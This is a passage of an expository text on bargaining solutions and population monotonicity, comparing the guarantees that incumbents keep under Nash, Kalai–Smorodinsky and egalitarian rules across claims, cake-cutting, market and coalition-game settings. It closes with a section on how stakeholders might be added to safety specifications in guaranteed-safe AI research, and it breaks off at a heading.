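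Driesen's paper on truncated leximin solutions drops Pareto optimality because real negotiations often end inefficiently. The other three axioms then allow a rule to give each party its leximin utility or a cap α, whichever is smaller. Unlike the caps on the egalitarian solution described earlier, α must be the same for every group. Any waste falls on the best-off parties, since the cap doesn't affect anyone below it.

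A cap of half a unit would stop B from gaining in the two-machine example, but it would not make the rule population monotonic in general. If each machine had only half a unit of time, B would still go from 1/4 to 1/3 when C and D arrived, because both amounts are below the cap.

Driesen finds that the two conditions that rule out caps on the egalitarian solution also rule them out here. Homogeneity leaves only leximin and permanent disagreement, and requiring every party to get more than zero then leaves only leximin. But if a rule must be fully scale invariant, the three axioms leave only permanent disagreement. Switching to the lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to avoid comparing utilities therefore loses some of leximin's advantages.

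That solution violates stability. Suppose C and D leave with their thirds of machine 2. A can now have at most 1/3 of a unit, while B can still have a full unit. The lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal fractions of these maxima, so A drops from 1/3 to 1/4 and B rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

Driesen's paper on the lexicographic version defends letting the agreement between remaining parties change when someone leaves. If ideal utilities influence what people concede, a departure that weakens one party's position relative to another's can reasonably alter their agreement. He therefore requires two remaining parties to keep their agreement only if their ideal utilities have changed in the same proportion.

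Leximin also brings back some of the disputes over admission that arise under the Nash solution. B would vote to admit D, while A and C would vote against. A and B would not disagree over admitting C, whose arrival leaves them with half a unit each.

A more technical weakness is that leximin is not continuous. Suppose someone discovers that the jobs of C and D can also run on machine 1, at a thousandth of their normal speed. Leximin would then give C and D the time B had been using, because even a tiny gain for the worst-off takes priority. B would fall from 2/3 of a unit to about 1/3, and the other three would gain about 0.0001 each. Lensberg remarks that such jumps might make someone using leximin in a cost-benefit analysis worry about the quality of their data.

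## How much an incumbent can lose when others arrive

Population monotonicity says that no incumbent may gain from an arrival, but puts no limit on how much an incumbent may lose. A rule can satisfy the axiom and still take nearly everything from someone. Thomson and Lensberg (1983), in *Guarantee structures for problems of fair division*, therefore compared rules by their worst cases. The guarantee of a rule F for n incumbents and m newcomers is

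G(F, n, m) = the smallest possible value of F_i(T) / F_i(S),

where i can be any of the incumbents, and S and T can be any problems before and after the newcomers arrive without resources. If the ratios come arbitrarily close to some number without reaching it, that number is the guarantee. A guarantee of 1/3, for example, means that every incumbent always keeps at least a third of its earlier utility.

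A rule that left everyone at the disagreement point would never make an incumbent worse off, so only rules that use the available gains are worth comparing. *Wary of the worst* (Harless, 2017) reports Thomson and Lensberg's finding that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximizes guarantees among anonymous and weakly Pareto optimal rules.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky guarantee

When every party's ideal utility is scaled to 1, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each incumbent the same utility, x, before m newcomers arrive. After they arrive, the parties can hold a lottery between the old outcome and the newcomers' ideal points. If the old outcome has probability 1/(1 + mx) and each newcomer's ideal point has probability x/(1 + mx), every party expects x/(1 + mx). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives everyone at least this much, so each incumbent keeps at least 1/(1 + mx) of its original utility.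 Since x is at most 1, this fraction is at least 1/(1 + m).

Incumbents lose the most when they all had their ideal payoffs before the newcomer arrived. Suppose A and B each have a machine to themselves, and C arrives with a job that needs both machines at once. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives each of the three half a unit of time, so A and B each lose half of what they had.

No anonymous, weakly Pareto optimal rule can have a guarantee higher than 1/(1 + m) when m newcomers arrive. If each of n incumbents has its own machine, the problem is symmetric and everyone gets a full unit. If m newcomers then arrive who all need the machine of one incumbent, A, they and A are in identical positions and have one unit to divide, so A gets at most 1/(1 + m).

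An incumbent is guaranteed the same minimum whether newcomers arrive one at a time or together. If the first takes half of an incumbent's utility, x falls to 1/2, so the next can take at most a third of what is left, and the one after that at most a quarter. After three arrivals the incumbent has at least 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 of its original utility, the same as if all three had come together. Incumbents who already share a crowded resource can lose less than the guarantee allows. If ten parties each have a tenth of their ideal, an eleventh can take at most an eleventh of anyone's utility.

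### The egalitarian guarantee depends on the scale

The egalitarian solution doesn't guarantee an incumbent any positive fraction of its earlier utility if utilities can be on any scale. Suppose an incumbent gets 1 when a newcomer gets 0, the newcomer gets ε when the incumbent gets 0, and they can agree on any lottery between these two outcomes. Equal gains give each of them ε/(1 + ε). The incumbent had 1 before the newcomer arrived, so it keeps about 1 per cent of its utility when ε is 0.01, and this fraction approaches zero as ε does.

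The incumbent's loss can also be substantial. When the household whose wiring burns 23 units of fuel an hour joins a neighbour that had the generator to itself, the neighbour's light falls from 24 hours to 1.

Incumbents regain some protection if every newcomer's ideal utility is at least some b > 0. Let x now be the incumbents' equal gain before the arrivals. The same kind of lottery shows that they keep at least the fraction 1/(1 + mx/b) of x. If every newcomer's ideal is at least x, this fraction is at least 1/(1 + m), as under Kalai–Smorodinsky. If there is one newcomer, whose ideal is half of x, the incumbents are guaranteed only a third of x.

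An egalitarian may not mind that the egalitarian solution guarantees incumbents so little. The guarantee compares each incumbent's utility with what it had earlier, and that comparison matters morally only if having had something gives a party a claim to keep part of it. On Thomson's argument for solidarity, the newcomer's claim is no less legitimate than an incumbent's, so an hour of light each could be a fair outcome no matter who arrived first. But people who have made plans around an agreement have a practical reason to care how far it can be revised. The egalitarian solution gives them little assurance unless they know something about who might join.

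### The Nash guarantee

Under the Nash solution, an incumbent can lose more than under Kalai–Smorodinsky, but the loss is still bounded. In one example, two incumbents, A and B, can reach the points (1, 1) and (2.366, 0.634), any lottery between them, and everything below. The product of their utilities is 1 at the first point and 1.5, its maximum, at the second, so the Nash solution gives A 2.366 and B 0.634.

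C then joins. A's and B's utilities must still form a point in the old feasible set, and the three utilities together can be at most 3. When C gets zero, this second limit does not restrict A and B any further, because their utilities could never add up to more than 3. The product of three utilities with a total of at most 3 is largest at (1, 1, 1), which is feasible, so the Nash solution selects it. A's utility falls to 42 per cent of its earlier level, while B's rises by 58 per cent.

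In the same problem, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from about (1.84, 0.78) to (1.11, 0.47, 1.41) when the third party joins, so each incumbent keeps 61 per cent. Compared with the Nash solution, A ends up only slightly better off and B gets less than half as much. A's fall under the Nash solution is steep partly because A started with its ideal utility of 2.366. A guarantee measures only the size of a fall, not how well off the party is afterwards.

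This example is the worst possible for two incumbents and one newcomer. To find the worst case in general, we can scale each party's utility so that the Nash solution gives everyone 1 after the arrivals. If y_1, …, y_n are the incumbents' earlier utilities on this scale, incumbent i keeps the fraction 1/y_i. The values y_i are subject to two limits.

1. As in the proof of Nash's theorem, no feasible point after the arrivals has a total utility above n + m. The incumbents' earlier outcome is still feasible if the newcomers get zero, so y_1 + … + y_n ≤ n + m.
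2. Before the arrivals, the incumbents could already have had 1 each. The Nash solution is proportionally fair, so moving from the old utilities to these could not have produced percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Hence 1/y_1 + … + 1/y_n ≤ n.

For two incumbents and one newcomer, both limits hold exactly when y_1 + y_2 = 3 and y_1 · y_2 = 3/2. The solutions are (3 + √3)/2 and (3 − √3)/2, or 2.366 and 0.634. In general, the largest value of y_1 that satisfies both limits gives the guarantee

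2 / (m + 2 + √(m² + 4m(1 − 1/n))).

| Newcomers | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash, two incumbents | Nash, as the number of incumbents grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 42% | 38% |
| 2 | 33% | 29% | 27% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.7% | 8.4% |

A lone incumbent has the same guarantee under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. With more incumbents, the Nash guarantee is modestly lower, but with m newcomers it always exceeds 1/(m + 2), the Kalai–Smorodinsky guarantee with m + 1 newcomers. Someone who rejects the Nash solution for violating population monotonicity can't base the objection mainly on the size of the losses, because the egalitarian solution satisfies the axiom and can impose far larger ones.

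The same numbers apply in reverse when someone gives up their claim and leaves the resources behind. If C leaves in the example, A's utility rises to 2.37 times what it was, and B's falls by 37 per cent. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one departure can at most double the utility of those who stay.

### Averaging over the incumbents

In his 1983 paper *Collective guarantee structures*, Thomson also proposed a measure for the incumbents as a group. A rule's group guarantee is the smallest possible average of the fractions the incumbents keep. Harless reports that the Nash solution maximizes this guarantee.

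The two limits above explain the result. The first limit means the average of the y_i is at most (n + m)/n. The average of reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average, so the incumbents keep at least n/(n + m) on average.

No anonymous, weakly Pareto optimal rule can do better. Suppose there are n machines and every job can run on any machine, but only on one at a time. Each of the n incumbents gets a full unit. When m newcomers arrive with jobs of the same kind, symmetry gives everyone n/(n + m) of a unit.

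Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, all incumbents keep the same fraction, so the group guarantee is again 1/(1 + m). When one newcomer joins ten incumbents, the incumbents keep at least 91 per cent on average under the Nash solution, but may keep only 50 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

Part of the difference comes from gains that go unused. Suppose ten incumbents each get one unit from their own machine, and a newcomer needs only the machine of one incumbent, A. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cuts all ten incumbents to half a unit, which leaves nine machines idle half the time. The Nash solution cuts only A to half a unit, and the other nine keep their full unit.

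The rest comes from the weight the Nash solution gives to how many parties are on each side. If the newcomer's job needs all ten machines at once, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution again gives everyone half a unit, and this time no machine is idle. The Nash solution gives each incumbent 10/11 and the newcomer 1/11. It protects the incumbents much better, but only because the newcomer gets less than a fifth of what it would get under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

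Averaging fractions does not require a common scale, unlike adding up the incumbents' utilities, which Harless calls questionable in bargaining problems for that reason. But an average can hide a heavy loss. In the example where A keeps 42 per cent and B gains 58 per cent, the average is exactly 100 per cent, even though A has lost more than half.

### Gains and uneven sacrifices

Under the Nash solution, the fractions the incumbents keep average at most 1, by the second limit in the derivation. A newcomer without resources can therefore benefit one incumbent, but the other incumbents' percentage losses add up to at least as much as that incumbent's percentage gain. For instance, when C and then D join A and B on the two machines, B's time rises by half in total and A's falls by half.

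Harless notes that Thomson proposed in 1987 to compare rules also by the opportunities they create, since an arrival may leave some incumbents better off. Under the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, population monotonicity rules out any gain. Under the Nash solution, the smallest y_1 that satisfies the two limits shows that an incumbent's utility can be multiplied by at most

2 / (m + 2 − √(m² + 4m(1 − 1/n))).

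With two incumbents, this allows a gain of 58 per cent from one newcomer and 71 per cent from two, so B's 50 per cent gain on the machines is short of the maximum. As the number of newcomers grows, the limit approaches n, so one of two incumbents could nearly double its utility. Whether such opportunities count in favour of the rule depends on how one judges B's gain.

A measure closer to solidarity is how evenly two incumbents share the loss. *Bargaining solutions and relative guarantees* (1989) divides the fraction that one incumbent keeps by the fraction that another keeps, and takes the smallest possible value of this ratio. That value is 1 for both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and the egalitarian solution, since all incumbents keep the same fraction under each. For the Nash solution with two incumbents and one newcomer, the two limits give 0.634/2.366, or about 0.27. Harless reports that minimizing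 the disparity of sacrifice leads to characterizations of the two population-monotonic solutions.

### Creditors and late claims

Harless applied guarantees to a simpler problem, in which several people have claims on a sum of money that is too small to cover them all, as when an estate is divided or a firm is liquidated. A rule must pay out the whole sum and give nobody more than they claimed. The rules he considers include these three.

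- Constrained equal awards pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim.
- Constrained equal losses makes everyone's shortfall the same, except that nobody gets less than zero.
- The Talmud rule applies equal awards to half of each claim. Once every half-claim is paid, it divides the remaining shortfall equally, except that nobody falls below half of their claim.

Suppose a firm has 100 left and owes A and B 50 each, so both expect full payment. A third creditor then claims 150.

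| Rule | A | B | Late creditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Talmud | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Harless proves that no rule for such problems can have a guarantee above 1/(1 + m) or a group guarantee above n/(n + m), the same bounds as in bargaining. He does not need to assume that the rule treats equal claims equally, because favouring one claimant leaves less for another, whose ratio then becomes the worst case.

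The three rules belong to a family with a parameter θ between 0 and 1, the fraction of each claim that the rule covers by equal awards before it turns to equal losses. With n ≥ 2 incumbents and m newcomers, the guarantee is the smaller of θ and 1/(1 + m), and the group guarantee is the smaller of θ and n/(n + m). Since 1/(1 + m) is at most 1/2, every rule in the family with θ ≥ 1/2 has the highest possible guarantee, including the Talmud rule (θ = 1/2). Since n/(n + m) approaches 1 as n grows, only constrained equal awards (θ = 1) always has the highest group guarantee. Both guarantees are zero for constrained equal losses (θ = 0).

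Harless cites work by Dagan and Volij showing that the Nash solution and the lexicographic extension of the egalitarian solution both correspond to constrained equal awards in claims problems. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution corresponds to a proportional rule that ignores any part of a claim above the sum available. In the example, this rule counts the late creditor's claim as 100 and pays 25, 25 and 50. As in bargaining, the Kalai–Smorodinsky counterpart has the highest guarantee and the Nash counterpart, constrained equal awards, has the highest group guarantee. But constrained equal awards also has the highest guarantee, so there is no need to choose between protecting each incumbent and protecting the group. Population monotonicity doesn't distinguish the rules either, since Harless calls it very mild in this setting and says that all seriously considered rules satisfy it.

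Rules with the highest guarantee can still differ widely. Harless constructs some that, once half of the total claims are paid, give priority to large claims, small claims or even particular people. Requiring stability, which he calls consistency, narrows the choice only when combined with further conditions. He proves that constrained equal awards is the only rule that is stable, has the highest group guarantees and has awards that change continuously with the sum available.

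For the Talmud rule, he adds protection for newcomers. Suppose A and B each claim 100 from a sum of 150, so each loses 25. A newcomer then arrives with a claim of 300, and the sum also grows by 300, so the shortfall is still 50. Constrained equal awards now pays A and B in full, and the newcomer bears the whole shortfall. The Talmud rule divides the shortfall equally, so each of the three loses about 17.

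Harless defines the dual guarantee as the smallest fraction of an earlier loss that an incumbent must still bear in such cases. The Talmud rule is the only stable rule that maximizes both guarantees and dual guarantees. For groups, no rule in the family maximizes both, because constrained equal awards is the only one that maximizes group guarantees and constrained equal losses is the only one that maximizes their dual.

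## Where the Nash violation occurs in dividing goods, and where it does not

Thomson's theorems require a rule to handle every feasible set that fits the model's assumptions. Someone who divides only certain kinds of goods faces fewer of these sets, and for some kinds, no incumbent ever gains from an arrival under the Nash solution.

*Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* identified the simplest case, in which people divide a single good. Suppose several people divide a stock of flour, and each extra gram adds less to a person's utility than the one before. Under the Nash solution, the last gram must raise everyone's utility by the same percentage, or moving a gram from one person to another would raise the product of their utilities. This percentage, u_i′(x_i)/u_i(x_i), falls as person i's amount x_i grows. When a newcomer takes some of the flour, at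 least one incumbent has less, so the last gram raises that person's utility by a higher percentage. The percentage must then be higher for every incumbent, so they all have less. With two goods, an incumbent who loses some of one good may also give up some of the other, and a second incumbent may receive it.

### Markets with equal incomes

In an equal-division market, everyone starts with the same share of every good and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. Equal shares are worth the same at any prices, so this amounts to giving everyone one token to spend. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, note that the market outcome maximizes the product of utilities whenever preferences are homothetic, meaning that people whose income doubles buy twice as much of everything. This requires a utility scale on which doubling a bundle doubles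 its utility.

We can check this by starting from the Nash division. Let the price of each good be the proportion by which an extra unit would raise the utility of anyone who consumes it, which is the same for all its consumers by the same reasoning as for flour. If doubling a bundle doubles its utility, then its utility is the sum of the amount of each good times the utility an extra unit of that good would add. Dividing this sum by the utility shows that everyone's bundle costs one token. Nobody can spend the token better, because no good offers them more utility per token than the goods they already buy.

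Chichilnisky and Thomson (1987) showed in *The walrasian mechanism from equal division is not monotonic* that, in a market that starts from equal division, an incumbent can gain when a newcomer arrives and the stock of goods stays the same. Thomson (2007) adds in *Fair Allocation Rules* that this can happen even with homothetic preferences, so an incumbent can also gain under the Nash solution in that case.

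If utility does not scale with the bundle, the Nash and market outcomes can differ. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) gives an example of a buyer who weighs percentage gains in utility against prices, as the Nash solution implicitly does. When the prices of two goods rise from about 0.045 and 0.09 to 0.42 each, the buyer's utility rises from 2.22 to 2.36. Under the Nash solution, an incumbent like this buyer could gain even when new arrivals make every good more expensive.

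### How a newcomer can make something cheaper

With homothetic preferences, an incumbent gains only if something it buys becomes cheaper. Suppose there is one unit of land and one unit of water. A uses both, B wants only land, and a newcomer, C, wants only water. B spends its whole token on land, so the price of land is one token plus whatever A spends on it. C's arrival therefore helps B if it leads A to spend less on land.

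Whether it does depends on how easily A can replace one good with the other. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which A changes the ratio of land to water when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The table assumes that A values the two goods symmetrically.

| A's elasticity of substitution | A's spending on land before C | After C | B's land before C | After C |
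|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |

The top row has the same numbers as the example with two machines, and B gains for the same reason. In the bottom row, A had been using only water and now turns to land, so B has to compete with A. B gains only when the elasticity is below 1.

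Thomson reports a general result in the same direction, which follows from work by Polterovich and Spivak. The equal-division market is population monotonic if a higher price for one good never reduces anyone's demand for another, and a higher income never leads anyone to buy less of any good.

He also describes a connection with the transfer paradox in trade theory, in which someone who gives away part of their endowment ends up better off and the recipient worse off. Jones showed in 1987 that with homothetic preferences and no substitution between goods, this paradox can occur in a market exactly when the market violates population monotonicity. In both cases, a change in who demands what shifts prices enough to outweigh the direct effect of having more or less.

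### Goods whose values add up

Many practical methods of division assume additive values, meaning that a collection of goods is worth the sum of its parts. Bogomolnaia and Moulin mention websites on which siblings or divorcing couples distribute 100 points among the goods they are dividing. The methods treat these points as utilities, because few people could rank every possible combination.

When values are additive, the Nash solution is population monotonic. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved this in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015) for a cake, the usual name for a resource, such as land or broadcasting time, whose parts different people value differently.

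1. Each slice goes to someone for whom it makes up the largest percentage of the value they receive. Otherwise, moving a little of it would raise the product.
2. Suppose some incumbents gain when a newcomer arrives, and consider a slice that used to belong to an incumbent who does not gain. It made up at least as large a percentage for its owner as for any of the gainers. The gainers now receive more in total and the owner does not, so the slice makes up a strictly larger percentage for the owner. It cannot pass to a gainer.
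3. The gainers must therefore be sharing only slices that they already held among themselves. They could have made the same exchange before the newcomer arrived, and all of them would have gained at nobody's expense. The earlier division would not have been Pareto optimal, which is impossible under the Nash solution.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai's proof of population monotonicity covers every rule that maximizes a sum of the parties' values after applying the same concave function to each. This includes maximizing total value, so population monotonicity does not by itself single out the Nash solution. But they also show that the Nash solution leaves nobody envious and never hurts anyone when the cake grows.

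The example of Ann, Ben, Cal and the three houses is consistent with the theorem, even though nobody there needed two houses at once. Each person could have at most one house, so Ann could not receive house 2 and also keep house 1. If people can instead own shares in several houses, Ann's and Ben's utilities each fall from 2 to 1.5 when Cal arrives.

The case for the Nash solution is therefore much stronger when values are additive. In one of Bogomolnaia and Moulin's examples, three people each want a different good and a fourth likes all three goods equally. If the fourth person arrives last, the Nash solution leaves each incumbent with 3/4 of their good. The lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which they call the Egalitarian rule, leaves each with 1/2. They admit that the Nash solution does not reward the newcomer for having flexible tastes, since the newcomer gets a quarter of each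 good, the same as in an equal split.

They also show that the lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can hurt someone when there is more to divide. In their example, three people each get their favourite good, worth 3/5 of the total value to each of them. A fourth good is then added that only the second and third people want. Even if those two share all of it, each has only 5/9 of their new total, so the rule moves some of the original goods to them from the first person. The Nash solution does not change the first person's share.

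### Pieces that must be connected

In Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017), *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting*, each person can use only one connected piece, as when a family needs a single plot of land to build a house or an advertiser needs one unbroken stretch of airtime. Under this restriction, no rule is at once proportional, Pareto optimal and population monotonic. A rule is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the cake by their own valuation.

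The proof uses a cake with seven slices.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Everyone values the whole cake at 7. When only Alice and Carl share it, each must get at least 3.5. If Carl gets his 3.5 from slices 2 and 4, his piece includes slice 3 and leaves Alice a value of at most 2. He must therefore have slice 7 and part of slice 4. His piece then includes slice 5, so Alice gets a value of at most 5.

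When Bob joins, he must receive slice 6, so Carl can no longer connect slices 4 and 7. Everyone must now get at least 7/3. To reach that on Bob's left, Carl would again need slice 3, and Alice would have too little. So Carl gets slice 7, worth 3 to him, and Alice gets everything to the left of Bob by Pareto optimality. Her value was at most 5 before Bob joined and is now 7, because Bob's piece separates Carl from the land that Carl used to share with her.

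The Nash solution follows this pattern, giving Alice and Carl 5 each when they are alone, then 7 to Alice and 3 to Carl when Bob arrives. Allowing lotteries changes neither outcome. Without lotteries, the Nash solution can also fail to be proportional. In another of Segal-Halevi and Sziklai's examples, a proportional division must give each of two people exactly half of the cake's value, but a less equal division has a larger product of values.

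They suggest giving up strict Pareto optimality instead. Their relative-equitable rule gives everyone the same fraction of the cake's total value and makes that fraction as large as possible. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution without lotteries, since each person's ideal is the whole cake. The rule is proportional and population monotonic. In the example, it reduces Alice and Carl from 5 to 3 each when Bob arrives, although Alice could have 7 without anyone else getting less.

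### The price of freedom from envy

Nobody in a market with equal incomes envies anyone else, because each person could have bought any other person's bundle. Kim (2004), in *Population monotonic rules for fair allocation problems*, proved that no efficient rule is both free of envy and population monotonic, even if all preferences are homothetic. Thomson notes that the proof needs at least eight people and preferences under which goods can be very hard to substitute.

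The conflict remains if we require only that nobody receive at least as much of every good as someone else and more of at least one. It remains even if we only forbid a person's bundle from falling below some tiny fixed fraction of another's.

Efficient, population-monotonic rules exist if envy is allowed. One gives each person a bundle they consider as good as some fraction of the entire stock, and the fraction is the same for everyone. Thomson describes this rule as population monotonic when people always want more of every good. If doubling a bundle doubles its utility, the rule is again the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It is efficient here because anyone can give up a little of a good to make everyone else better off. Everyone also does at least as well as with an equal share of each good, a guarantee that Kim finds compatible with population monotonicity.

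The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can produce envy. Suppose there is one unit each of land and water to divide among four people. One wants only land, two want only water, and the fourth values a unit of either equally. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone 2/5 of their ideal. The fourth person's ideal is 2 units, so they get 4/5 of a unit in total, made up of 3/5 of the land and 1/5 of the water. The person who wants land gets the other 2/5 of it and envies the fourth person, who has more of both goods. The Nash solution gives the fourth person half the land and no water, and the other three get half a unit each of the good they want. Nobody is envious, but the fourth person gets only a quarter of their ideal.

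This makes choosing between the rules harder than a comparison of bargaining axioms suggests. A family dividing an estate may care more about avoiding envy than about what would happen if another heir appeared, but it may care more about solidarity if new heirs keep appearing.

### Networks and diminishing returns

Jain and Vazirani (2010) defined Eisenberg–Gale markets, a broad class whose outcomes maximize a product of utilities weighted by each buyer's money. The class includes networks that share capacity by proportional fairness. *Structural properties of proportional fairness* (2007) notes that proportional fairness is the Nash solution if a user's utility is a linear function of their data rate.

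Jain and Vazirani call a market competition monotone if giving one buyer more money never raises another buyer's utility. *Maintaining Matroid Intersections Online* (2023) treats an arrival as a buyer whose budget rises from 0 to 1. A competition-monotone market is therefore population monotonic.

In an important part of this class, the only limits are on the total utility of each group S. Let v(S) be the most that the members of S can have in total. Such a market is competition monotone if and only if v has diminishing returns, meaning that adding a party to a larger group never raises the total by more than adding it to a smaller group within it. Jain and Vazirani proved that diminishing returns are sufficient, and Chakrabarty and Devanur later proved that they are necessary, in *On Competitiveness in Uniform Utility Allocation Markets*.

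The two-machine example fails this test. Adding B to A alone does not raise the possible total, because both need machine 1, but adding B to a group of A and C raises it by one unit, because B and C can run together if A does not.

Networks in which all traffic comes from one source pass the test. *Large deviations of the stationary measure of networks under proportional fair allocations* (2012) lists tree networks, and many wireless ones, as cases where more traffic of one kind never speeds up the rest. In a tree whose branches all share one trunk, each user competes with nested groups of users, first on a branch and then on the trunk. Unlike A's loss on the machines, one user's loss on the trunk cannot free capacity on a separate link for someone else.

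When returns diminish in this way, one-for-one transfers of utility can turn any efficient outcome into any other. The Nash and leximin solutions then both choose the outcome at which no transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off one is possible. They leave no gains unused, and nobody already present gains when someone arrives. The impossibility result for strictly Pareto optimal rules does not apply here, because its proof needs problems like the one with the two machines.

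Network engineers care about this property because traffic can surge. Feuillet, Jonckheere and Prabhu (2011), in *Bandwidth sharing networks with priority scaling*, study networks that give a type of traffic less weight the more it surges. If the network is monotone, they can tell whether it will recover from a surge by checking whether it would be stable if all other traffic had full priority. In other networks, the answer can depend on how the different types of traffic interact.

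### Newcomers who bring resources

For newcomers who bring resources, Thomson suggests a broader requirement that applies to people who own and trade goods. An arrival should affect all incumbents in the same direction, so that either none loses or none gains.

Ordinary markets violate this requirement. Suppose Ann owns a unit of bread and Ben a unit of wine, and each person's utility is the square root of the product of their bread and wine. They trade half a unit for half a unit, and each gets a utility of 0.5. Cal then arrives with the same tastes and another unit of bread. Wine becomes twice as expensive as bread, so Ben's utility rises to 0.71 and Ann's falls to 0.35. Thomson notes that markets can violate the requirement even if everyone owns goods in the same proportions and has homothetic preferences.

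The egalitarian solution always satisfies population monotonicity, whatever newcomers bring, because it gives incumbents equal gains both before and after the newcomers arrive, so their gains rise or fall together. Everyone would get 0.47 after Cal arrives, so Ann and Ben would both lose a little. If Cal brought two units of bread, everyone would get 0.58, and Ann and Ben would both gain.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail the requirement because a newcomer's resources may raise one incumbent's ideal payoff but not another's. Suppose A and B share one machine equally, and C arrives with its own job and a tool that doubles the output of A's job. The solution gives each job a third of the machine's time. A's output rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while B's falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Equal gains would give all three an output of 0.4.

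### When nobody should lose

In coalition games, the axiom requires that no incumbent lose when a party joins. Whether a rule satisfies it depends largely on how the benefits of cooperation grow. In a convex game, a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one within it. As Sonmez notes, Sprumont showed that the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all orders of arrival, is population monotonic on these games.

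Other well-known methods can violate population monotonicity even in simple convex cases. One method charges each airline the cost it adds to a shared runway and divides the remaining cost equally. If two airlines need runways costing 4 and 10, their fees are 2 and 8. Sonmez finds that when a third airline joins and needs a runway costing 9, the first airline's fee rises to 3, even though the total cost stays at 10.

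An egalitarian might prefer to divide the total as equally as possible without giving any group a reason to leave. *Population monotonicity and egalitarianism* (2025), by Dietzenbacher and Doğan, examines when this is compatible with the requirement that nobody lose. The core of a game contains the divisions that give every group at least what it could earn on its own. An egalitarian selection is a division in the core from which any single transfer from a richer to a poorer player would give a division outside the core.

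For convex games, the Dutta–Ray solution meets both requirements. It first finds the group with the highest worth per member and gives each member that amount, then repeats this with the remaining parties and the worth they add. Suppose parties 1 and 2 can earn 6 together, all three can earn 7, and no other group can earn anything. Parties 1 and 2 get 3 each whether or not party 3 is present, and party 3 gets 1. An equal division of 7 would give parties 1 and 2 less than the 3 each they get without party 3.

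Dietzenbacher and Doğan identify the largest class of games in which the two requirements are compatible. It includes all convex games and some others. On this class, only the Dutta–Ray solution is efficient and population monotonic, so the equality follows from those two conditions. This result depends on the games outside the convex class, because on convex games alone the Shapley value is also efficient and population monotonic. In the example, the Shapley value gives party 3 only 1/3.

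### Features that predict a Nash violation

A Nash violation requires at least two incumbents. When they are dividing goods, the warning sign is that losing one good makes someone give up another. This may happen because the person needs both together, as with the two machines, or because there is a limit on what each person may hold, as with the houses. On the connected cake, the slices' values are additive, and the violation comes only from where the pieces lie.

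A violation also requires that another incumbent wants the second good and that the person giving it up has to cut back. Suppose A's job on the two machines never needs more than a tenth of a unit of time. The problem still fails the test of diminishing returns, but A gets its tenth both before and after C arrives, and B's share stays at nine tenths. Chakrabarty and Devanur's test covers every distribution of money, so a problem can fail it without producing a violation when everyone has the same amount.

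The size of the violation depends on how hard it is to replace one good with another. In the land and water example, B gains 33 per cent when A needs the two in fixed proportions, but only 14 per cent when A's elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Anyone who wants to use the Nash solution can therefore check for strong complements and for limits on what people may hold before considering who might arrive.

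## Adding a stakeholder to the specification of an AI system

Thomson's question also arises for AI systems when a developer has promised to respect certain people's interests and someone else then asks to be included. The clearest case is guaranteed safe AI, a proposal for building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at each of ten steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification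 has at least a 90 per cent chance of satisfying it in reality.

In 2026 this is still a research programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, backs it with £59 million, according to its web page *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI systems for the purpose because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and ends in late 2027. World models that a verifier can analyse are also at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026)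 presents them as a vision, and Yu warns in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe.

Somebody also has to decide what the specification should contain. Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally settle which risks are acceptable. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) raises the same problem for systems that learn from human feedback or from a list of written principles, where people's input may conflict, and proposes an agenda based on the theory of collective decisions. Ammann names "quantitative bargaining solutions" as one way to combine stakeholders' preferences about risk. The programme wants to explore these solutions, but Ammann does not choose a particular one.

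### A specification as a list of floors

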